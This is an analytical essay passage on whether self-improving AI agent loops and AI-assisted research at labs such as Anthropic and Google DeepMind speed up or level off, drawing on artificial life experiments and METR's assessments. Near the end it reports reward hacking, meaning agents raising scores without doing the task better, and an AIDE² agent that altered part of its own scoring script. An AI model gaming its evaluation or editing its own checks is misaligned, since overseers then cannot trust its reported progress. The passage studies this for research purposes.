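*TerraLingua* (2026) follows Tierra in not scoring its inhabitants, but makes each one a language model. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid with 50 units of energy each. They lose one unit per step, regain energy by eating, and die after at most 100 steps. An agent can spend energy on an offspring, which inherits its personality scores with mutations. Agents can also leave notes that others can read, edit, carry away or destroy. The model's weights never change, so the notes are the only lasting record of what earlier generations learned.

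The experiment compared eight versions of this world, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps each. Six of them show the main pattern:

| Version | Average survival of the population (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| No encouragement to choose goals | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
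| The same, with plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |

Agents told to be creative wrote the most notes each but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations soon died out. More memory did not help either. In the standard version, agents built on each other's notes in long chains, which a second language model traced. The longest chain in a run averaged 175 links, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. Chains were much shorter when agents could not read notes, but this is nearly true by definition, because a note counts as a descendant only if its writer drew on an earlier one.

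The second model also scored each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes in the run. Most notes scored zero, and in the standard version only about 0.4 percent scored above 3. *TerraLingua* still concludes that the system supports open-ended cultural evolution, because chains of notes were long and the notes fairly complex. The novelty scores only weakly support this conclusion. Early notes can score high because there are few others to compare them with, and one that said only "Hello, I'm alive!" got a 5 at the first step. The percentages also combine notes from the whole run, so they cannot show whether new ideas were still appearing near the end.

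Notes cannot alter the world's physics, which limits what agents can invent. For example, one agent announced an "energy sharing portal", but it was only a note with instructions to use the existing command for giving energy away. *TerraLingua* suggests adding objects or code that could change the environment.

### Do the remedies only move the limit?

Even if all these results hold, each remedy may only move the limit elsewhere. A system may instead run out of behaviours that its description can distinguish, cells in its grid, or ground that its walkers can cross. If a language model judges new tasks, its judgements may become the limit. A model that never learns anything new might reject a valuable task because it resembles nothing in its training data, or keep approving small variations on familiar tasks. This last limit is conjecture, but researchers acknowledge the others in their own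 systems.

A limit does not matter if it is far enough away, as Wiser and colleagues argued about Avida, but the number of possibilities is a poor guide to the distance because most of them can be similar. The agent AdA levelled off even though its simulated world offered 25 billion possible tasks. Hughes and colleagues, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, think that with ten times the computing AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended. A bigger agent and more tasks did widen what AdA could do, so the limit can move again.

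Wang and colleagues instead argue that obstacle courses will run out, but that POET itself is "arguably unbounded" and would carry on in a world with an endless supply of problems. This is plausible, since nothing in POET's three steps refers to a final goal. But nobody has yet supplied such a world, and the enhanced version already needed more training per course as the courses got harder, so progress could keep slowing even if the problems never ran out.

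The best reply is probably that language models remove the limit that stopped POET. A task written as code can be anything a computer can simulate, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents could also use the internet as their environment. They believe that models trained on human data can search this enormous space without getting stuck producing useless novelty, which earlier systems could not do.

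However, a system that can express every task may still fail to find the next useful one. Enhanced POET's landscape network can also express any landscape, and its designers still expect a plateau. Hughes and colleagues themselves say that extending the evolution of code beyond specific domains is an open problem. So language models may have moved the limit very far, but no one knows how far.

It also matters whether people or the system itself removes the limit. When the original POET ran out of courses, people worked out why and gave it a new way to describe them. Mouret and Clune left a grid that grows by itself to future work. A closed loop would have to detect that its description, encoding or judge was holding it back, then replace it with a better one. ASAL++ automates a small part of this by using a model to choose its targets, but that model doesn't change.

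### How strong is the evidence for longer progress?

The novelty search experiment is the best controlled, because its versions differed only in what they rewarded. It shows that rewarding novelty can get a search past an obstacle that stops goal-driven search. But each run ended as soon as a robot reached the goal, so the experiment did not test how long the search would keep producing novelty. The MAP-Elites comparisons show greater variety for the same number of evaluations, but this does not show that the search keeps going for longer.

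Enhanced POET provides the most direct evidence of longer progress because its measure, ANNECS, counts the new problems a system creates and solves over time. Enhanced POET kept adding to that count for at least three times as many iterations as the original POET, but it was tested in only one kind of world and made several changes at once. *TerraLingua* varies its conditions carefully, but its populations survived longest when agents could not read each other's notes, so longer survival did not come with more building on earlier work.

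No experiment has shown that any of these systems would continue without limit, and MAP-Elites with a fixed grid would not. The Enhanced POET runs ended before the curve flattened, so nobody knows how much further it would have risen.

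## Do self-improving AI agents level off in the same way?

The third premise of the argument is that AI research loops have the features that stopped the artificial life systems. Researchers have now published results from several loops that rewrite the code of AI agents, so we can check how such loops behave as well as how they are built. However, none of the runs below went past 200 rounds, while the Avida populations that looked finished had run for 200,000 generations. One round can bring more change than one generation, since a language model can add a thousand lines of code in one edit, but a flat stretch of ten or twenty rounds is still weak evidence that a loop has leveled off.

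### What the loops change and what scores them

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves a coding agent. Archived agents are more likely to become parents if they score highly, and less likely if they already have many working offspring. The parent edits its own code, but a fixed routine sets what it works on. The designers wrote this routine for coding tasks, and it generates the instruction from the parent's code and test results. *Hyperagents* removes this restriction. It combines the "task agent", which solves problems, and the "meta agent", which edits code, into a single program that can rewrite any part of itself.

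*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents learn from each other. It picks two parents at a time and shows each one both parents' earlier code changes, along with the logs of a task that each one failed. It favours parents that score well and solve different tasks from the agents most like them, a milder version of the reward in novelty search. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole population. For a chosen task, a language model compares the records of the agents that have tried it and describes the pattern to the parent.

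*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system made of two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed sum of money to improve some code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system keeps the rewrite only if the new research agent scores higher on average than every earlier version, on data it could not see while it worked.

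| Loop | What it may change | What scores it | Rounds per run | Score at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, but not the routine that says what to change | Polyglot, 225 coding tasks in six languages | 80 | 14% to 31% |
| Hyperagents | All of the agent's code | Polyglot | 80 | 8% to 27% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | The agent's scaffold | Polyglot | 20 | 38% to 88% |
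| Group-Evolving Agents | The agent's scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software | 30 | 20% to 71% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | The agent's scaffold | Polyglot | 10 | 65% to 97% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | The agent's scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 52% to 72% |
| AIDE² | The research agent's scaffold | Hidden data for three kinds of AI research task | 99 | 0.703 to 0.778 |

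None of these loops trains a language model, and people chose the tasks and the scoring rules in all of them.

### How the scores rise and flatten

These scores depend heavily on the language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50 percent of its SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it had evolved with. According to figures that Yan and colleagues collected, the same agent solved 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33 percent with o3-mini. Their own starting agent, which used a newer DeepSeek model, solved 52 percent before any evolution. The protocols differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a newer model can improve scores as much as 80 rounds of rewriting can.

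Weng and colleagues switched models during their SWE-bench run, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first 20 rounds and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last ten. Scores rose faster in the middle and late rounds. They think this may be because the archive by then held enough ideas to combine, but the change of model is a simpler explanation for at least part of the speedup.

However, it does not explain why sharing helped. They also ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same sequence of models and the same number of agents, and it reached only 57 percent on SWE-bench and 68 percent on Polyglot. The best agent from the SWE-bench run with sharing contained eight of the nine most useful tools that evolved, while the best agent without sharing contained five. The other four had appeared elsewhere in that run's archive but never reached the leading agent.

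Yan and colleagues kept the model fixed, so their curves are easier to interpret. Their method reached a perfect score on the 60 Polyglot tasks used for selection in the second generation. They extended one run of each method to 20 generations. Weng's method improved in steps until generation 13, when it solved 91.7 percent of the tasks, and did not improve after that.

The perfect score was partly luck, because the loop tests each agent once on these tasks and picks the highest result. In five further tests, the selected agent solved 96 percent of the tasks on average.

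On SWE-bench, the best agents from Yan's method solved 75 percent of the 60 tasks used for selection, and 85 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one agent in the population. For Weng's method, the figures were 70 and 84 percent. Yan's method therefore combined more of its population's abilities in a single agent, but the two populations could solve almost the same share of tasks. In both runs of Yan's method, nine of the 60 tasks were never solved.

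AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites in eight days, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Two further runs accepted two and four. Srikanth and colleagues describe the seven as a sustained trend, but the count alone is weak evidence of one. Suppose the rewrites had no tendency to get better, and all the grades were random draws from the same distribution. The second grade would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of new records would then be

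1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The three runs averaged 4.3. Records of this kind also become rarer over time, with their total growing roughly as the logarithm of the number of attempts. Even a loop that made unrelated guesses would therefore show a rising curve that slows down with no obvious end.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence that AIDE² made real progress. The final agent beat the starting agent on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. It also matched or beat a commercial research agent that people at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. But the agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks, one on machine learning competitions and one on weather forecasting. It is therefore unclear whether the agent improved in general during the second half of the run.

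### Removing the archive or the self-modification

*Hyperagents* tests which parts of such a loop matter by removing them. The agents had two jobs. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, and the other was to write a reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk during evolution, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which works best if it jumps. Each version of the loop ran five times for 100 rounds. These are the median scores on the final tests:

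| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent cannot change | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these jobs by people | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The scores for paper decisions exaggerate the difference. The starting agent got zero because its answers were not in the required format. A coin toss in the right format would score about 0.5, so most of the rise to 0.71 could come from fixing the format. An existing human-designed reviewing agent scored 0.63. The robot scores are a fairer comparison, and the full system also did significantly better on those than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. Its lead over the version that people had adapted was not statistically significant on either task.

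The version without an archive is hard to interpret because it also lacked selection. Each new agent replaced its parent even if it was worse. AIDE² always edits the best agent so far and still improved, although its outer agent can read about earlier attempts. So these results don't show that a loop needs to branch from many past candidates.

### When past attempts mislead the proposer

A record of past attempts can also do harm. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both put such a record into the prompt of a frozen model, and *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* compares them with the same model starting from scratch each time. The task is to improve DREAMPlace, a chip-design program that moves a chip's components step by step to shorten the wiring. The model must write a rule that sets the size of each step. The components may overlap only slightly in the final layout.

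The model was Qwen3-8B, which is small. With 16 attempts per chip, the plain model found a better rule than OpenEvolve for nine of the 16 chips and than ShinkaEvolve for eleven. The margin over OpenEvolve is narrow, but the loops could learn from their mistakes, so they should have had a clear advantage.

The paper proposes an explanation based on Bayes' rule. Let A be the best program and H the history of earlier attempts in the prompt. Then

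P(A | task, H) / P(A | task) = P(H | task, A) / P(H | task)

The left side is the factor by which the history changes the chance of writing the best program. The history contains the model's own mistakes, which it is likely to write, so P(H | task) is fairly high. But mistaken reasoning that contradicts the best program is unlikely to appear alongside it, so P(H | task, A) is low. The ratio is therefore below 1, and the history makes the model less likely to write the best program.

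In one OpenEvolve run, for example, the components still overlapped too much, and the model concluded that the moves had to shrink faster. It wrote a rule that cut them by a further 5 percent at each step. These cuts compound, so after 100 steps the moves would be about 0.4 percent of their original size, compared with 61 percent under the usual rule. The components then hardly moved, and the program received the fixed penalty for an illegal layout, as had the program it was meant to improve on.

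Stronger models can also have this problem. When GPT-5.5 answered from scratch 16 times, it beat the standard hand-set rule on every chip, by 1.6 percent on average. The same model in Codex, a coding agent that revises its own programs, did 9 percent worse than the rule on average. Codex still beat the rule on nine of the 16 chips, and a single chip accounts for more than half of the average loss.

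But the effect does not appear everywhere. On four GPU programming tasks, OpenEvolve ranked slightly above the plain model, and ShinkaEvolve tied with it. With Gemma, another small model, both loops ranked above the plain model after one and four attempts, but below it after 16.

The paper's remedy is to train the model on its best programs instead of showing it those programs. An archive keeps good programs that differ from each other. Every training step uses fresh attempts, and every second step also uses the top four archived programs for each chip. After training on four chips, Qwen3-8B ranked well above both loops across all 16 chips and came close to GPT-5.5.

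A written summary of the same experience helped less than training on it. When GPT-6 Astra turned the training logs into instructions for the plain model, the wiring was 0.9 percent longer than with the trained model. Another method, ThetaEvolve, trains the model but also keeps showing it old programs, and it ranked no higher than OpenEvolve. This fits the idea that the old programs in the prompt are the problem. But the training lasted only 16 steps, so it doesn't show whether a loop that updates its model would level off later.

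AIDE² also moved away from long histories. Its starting agent put every earlier attempt into each prompt. The final agent used a short summary instead, and added up to three recent error messages only if at least 15 percent of attempts had crashed. This made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. The change may have helped for a different reason, though, because shorter prompts leave more of the budget for further attempts.

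### Does the improved agent make better improvements?

Yampolskiy distinguishes improving from getting better at improving, and only the latter could make a loop speed up. In the main run of AIDE², Weco AI's own commercial agent proposed all 99 rewrites of the research agent, and it stayed the same while the research agent improved. The final research agent had a remedy for plateaus. It grouped its programs under five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and every five steps it continued its best program under a different strategy. The outer loop, however, kept choosing its candidates by a fixed rule.

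Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the commercial agent. Each ran three times for 50 steps, from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the commercial agent after about 40. They consider the test inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more would have been too expensive. The loop produced a better research agent, but there is no good evidence that this agent is better than the commercial one at improving agents.

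*Hyperagents* has a more positive result. Its researchers took agents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards and gave them a new job, grading solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They froze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds, and measured how much the best of these improved on the task agent it started with:

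| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| New | New | 0.00 |
| New | Evolved on the other jobs | 0.10 |
| Evolved on the other jobs | New | 0.62 |
| Evolved on the other jobs | Evolved on the other jobs | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, so this loop did get better at making improvements. The evolved versions added a record of which changes had helped and a memory for conclusions and plans. One entry describes a change that over-corrected, causing the agent to accept 94 percent of papers, and includes a plan for a stricter version.

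However, the new task agent again scored zero because of its output format. Part of what the evolved meta agents had learned may have been to check the format, which is useful but hard to repeat. A longer experiment, in which the meta agents could keep changing, also suggests that gains are hard to repeat. After 200 rounds, the loops that started with evolved agents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not significant. The evolved meta agents had already reached 0.63 in 50 rounds while frozen, so another 150 rounds with self-modification added almost nothing. A better improver therefore gave the loop a large head start but not a clearly higher final score.

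*Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The studies by Weng and Yan did not directly test whether later agents were better at producing their successors.

### Research questions without a score

A computer can calculate the score in all of these loops. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested an agent on research questions that have no such score. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use plus additional computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's two papers as they would for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them 2 and 1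 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Each run was a research loop in which an agent proposed ideas, tested them and revised them, though the agents did not rewrite themselves. Both loops got stuck early. The agent on the data question dismissed six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Yet the agents did almost all of the engineering themselves, including repairs to rented computers that kept crashing.

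Each agent also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft in 15 rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave too much weight to a lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, but they repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent used up its money in just over two days but otherwise failed in similar ways.

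In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their summary of the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect faster progress on tasks with checkable results but do not think this alone will make AI progress explosive. They leave open whether self-improvement depends on open-ended research.

Loops do much better when someone has already turned the goal into a measurement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers, and still worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

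It is less clear how well AI can judge research when no such measurement exists. The AI reviewers in the two case studies raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers deserved to be rejected. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would therefore have looked just as good. Human judgement is also an inconsistent standard. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

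### Which stalls have a known cause?

The third premise holds for some of these loops, but not all of their stalls have a counterpart in artificial life. The clearest match is Yan's loop, which ran out of tasks when it reached a perfect score on Polyglot, like an Avida population that has mastered all nine logic functions. We can't tell from that score how good the agents could have become, and people could restart progress by adding harder tasks.

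The language model may have limited how much the agents could improve, which would explain why none of them solved the last nine SWE-bench tasks. These loops improve the scaffold but keep the same language model. Similarly, complexity in Geb levelled off when Channon raised only one of two limits. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did better with a newer model, which supports this explanation, but nobody has shown that a better model would solve those nine tasks.

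When *Hyperagents* removed the archive, every new agent became a parent regardless of its score. This resembles Chromaria without an entry condition, where behaviour decayed. The runs with a fixed meta agent are closer to Tierra, where Taylor conjectured that evolution suffered because it could not change the machinery that turns descriptions into offspring. Agents in those runs improved less than when the meta agent could change. The comparison is loose because a meta agent designs offspring, while Tierra's processor only runs them.

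Reward hacking, where agents raise their score without doing the task better, did not stop AIDE², although it seems an obvious danger for a loop that selects agents by score. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on code for graphics processors and counted how often a speed-up in an isolated test failed to carry over to real training. This fell from 55 percent of 38 cases for the starting agent to 32 percent for the final one. Hiding the data used for selection probably helped. The final agent also contained a repair to a faulty scoring script, which had crashed on all its test cases whenever one of them failed. The repair was harmless, but it shows that the loop could alter part of its own evaluator.

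The stagnation of OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on chip design does not fit any known cause from artificial life. Artificial life populations also got stuck at local optima, but their mutations were equally random however many failures came before. Learning from past attempts should be a language model's main advantage over random mutation, but the model can draw the wrong lesson from its failures and stagnate in a way that Tierra could not.

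The two case studies match only in part. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, much as a search that rewards only the final result fails to keep the simpler steps that lead to it. But the Avida programs that never evolved EQU got no feedback about what was missing, while the research agents had reviews that covered many of the main faults and most of their budget left to fix them.

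## Is AI speeding up AI research at the laboratories?

The loops that rewrite agents kept their language model fixed. At the companies that train the models, AI now helps to produce the next model, while people still direct the work. Forecasts of takeoff are mostly about this setting, where the evidence so far suggests acceleration more than a plateau. But this evidence is harder to interpret than a curve from Avida, because nobody can rerun a company's year of research with the AI removed.

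### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed investigation of a single company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had the equivalent of two to three people working full time at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until the end of October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

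The main public evidence for this is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's index puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a says how sharply scores rise with capability. A fitting procedure then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

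Suppose a is 1. A model should then score 12 percent if its capability is 2 below the benchmark's difficulty, 50 percent if the two are equal, 88 percent if its capability is 2 above, and 98 percent if it is 4 above. Each step is a gain of 2 in capability, but the last adds only 10 points to the score. The index can therefore keep rising at a steady rate while scores on one benchmark after another flatten out, as long as people keep adding harder benchmarks.

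An index of this kind favours well-specified tasks because it can only use tasks that somebody has scored. Scoring is easy when there is an answer key or an automatic test, and choosing a research direction has neither. Passing a test is also easier than doing useful work. METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

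METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio also depends on the index's formula, since a different one could stretch or compress the upper part of the scale.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 presumably overstates the change. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores less reliable.

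The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. With the internal models added, the jump looks more like a faster trend, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These few extra data points matter a lot because, as the Avida populations show, one jump is weak evidence about what comes next.

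### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

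A new training method could steepen a capability curve. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Benchmark scores can therefore rise faster even if AI does none of the research.

Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders rather than a measurement.

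Anthropic's own account had been more cautious. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

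The two most similar-sounding statements, METR's "twice as fast" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", use different baselines. METR's index compares the current pace with the pace before October 2025, while Anthropic's statement compares research with AI to the same research without it. Anthropic's ratio could be higher than METR's if AI already helped somewhat in 2025, or lower if things other than AI also improved.

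### Google DeepMind's two answers

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month before METR's findings, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The article also reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

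On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He used the term more loosely than most researchers do and did not claim that the loop runs on its own. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he meant that AI systems help researchers to design, tune and debug the next models and to generate training data for them.

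These statements can both be true. Google released three more Gemini 4 models in the weeks after Argon, so the later statement covers work that the October report did not. AI can also contribute a great deal without speeding up progress. If the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last one, and AI doubles the work a team gets through, the pace stays the same. Without AI, it would have halved. Progress in the long-term bacteria experiment slowed in roughly this way, as improvements became harder and nothing made up for the difficulty.

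One of the statements may also be less careful than the other, since a safety report and an interview about new products have different purposes. Google has published no outside assessment comparable to METR's. The October report is the better evidence because it addresses the pace directly, but it is weak evidence about the months since.

### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If AI were speeding up research in general, more discoveries should be appearing in public. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected every data series on discoveries it could find and checked whether the slope changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

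The sharpest rise was in disclosed security flaws. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. For cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the count went from 9 to 36 by late June. Across all software, the number of disclosed flaws rose 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers are known to exploit rose 10 percent.

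In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. Combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers do not necessarily mean more mathematics. METR also counted three problems from older lists of open problems that AI had helped solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which turned out to be false in three or more dimensions. The evidence has since become stronger, because the Riemann hypothesis, still open in August, was proved with AI assistance in November.

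METR saw no clear change in any of seven series for algorithms. One of them, the NanoGPT speedrun, is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time on fixed hardware, which is close to AI research. Five contributions were openly credited to AI, and they made up a fairly small share of the overall progress. AI use that contestants did not mention may also account for some of the faster progress since September 2025.

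Another of the seven series was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to about 2.3713. In October, OpenAI published a faster, AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as those six combined. Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). In November, a second AI-generated proof showed that no method can do better. The exponent had therefore still been above its limit during the years of slow progress.

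METR considers several reasons why the speedup appeared first in security. People may have spent more on looking for flaws, or language models may be better suited to the task. Companies also have a strong incentive to publish fixes for security flaws but keep cheaper training methods secret. An acceleration in AI research could therefore be large but nearly invisible outside the laboratories.

### Why the measures disagree

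Anthropic has published more figures about its own work than any of these public series contain, and they are much larger:

| Measure | Reported change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code that a typical engineer merges per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Staff estimates of their own output with AI | 4 times as much as without it, in March 2026 | Errors in people's judgement of themselves |
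| Claude's speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | Choosing the goal and the test |
| Capability index | Rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Tasks without a clear answer |
| Public records for algorithms | No clear change by August 2026 | Discoveries that companies keep secret |

The figures measure different stages of the work, so they conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that the increase still plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. He adds that this could be wrong if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if people use it for code they would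 not have bothered to write before, which is perhaps 5 to 20 percent as valuable as ordinary code.

A rough calculation shows how much the value of the extra code matters. Suppose an engineer used to write one unit of ordinary code a day and now writes eight, and the seven extra units are all less useful. If each extra unit is worth 5 percent of an ordinary one, the day's work is worth 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35 times as much as before. At 20 percent, it is worth 2.4 times as much.

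The pace of research increases by less than researchers' productivity, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa guesses that researchers must be about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace. If so, the staff's estimate that they are 4 times as productive could be roughly consistent with an index that rises 1.9 times as fast.

That would require the staff estimate to be right, which is doubtful. It is the median answer from 130 employees, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the estimate means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers this very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts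 about an earlier Anthropic survey. It criticized the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

The gap between the 52-fold speed-up and the slow NanoGPT contest probably comes from their different starting points. Anthropic's test begins with code that a skilled person could make four times as fast in four to eight hours, so many easy speed-ups remain. Contestants had worked on the NanoGPT record for years and had already found most of the easy ones. The contest is more informative about stagnation because it shows how much Claude adds to the best existing work, whereas the test shows how quickly it can make improvements that are already partly known. However, five contributions are very few to judge by.

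### Can progress speed up and still level off?

The data suggest that progress has not already levelled off, at least at Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence about whether it will level off later. METR's steeper stretch is only about a year long, and an S-shaped curve also speeds up before it flattens. A logistic curve, the standard example, speeds up until half of its total rise is complete, so if progress is following one and still speeding up, at least half of the rise is still to come.

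These loops are also not closed. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, and two of its experiments suggest how far this might change. In one, Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked models to suggest the next step. A second model, which was given the outcome of each session, compared these suggestions with what the researcher had done. It rated the AI's suggestion higher in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when people had made bad decisions, so the results show that the models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

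The other experiment came closer to a closed loop. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who worked for about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, a pattern also seen in other loops with a fixed evaluator.

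Computing power grew every year in both the slower and the faster period. So even if faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration, the data cannot show what would happen if compute stayed fixed, as the definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires.

METR's search for bottlenecks is the part of its work most directly relevant to stagnation. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell which ones METR considered or how close any of them might be.

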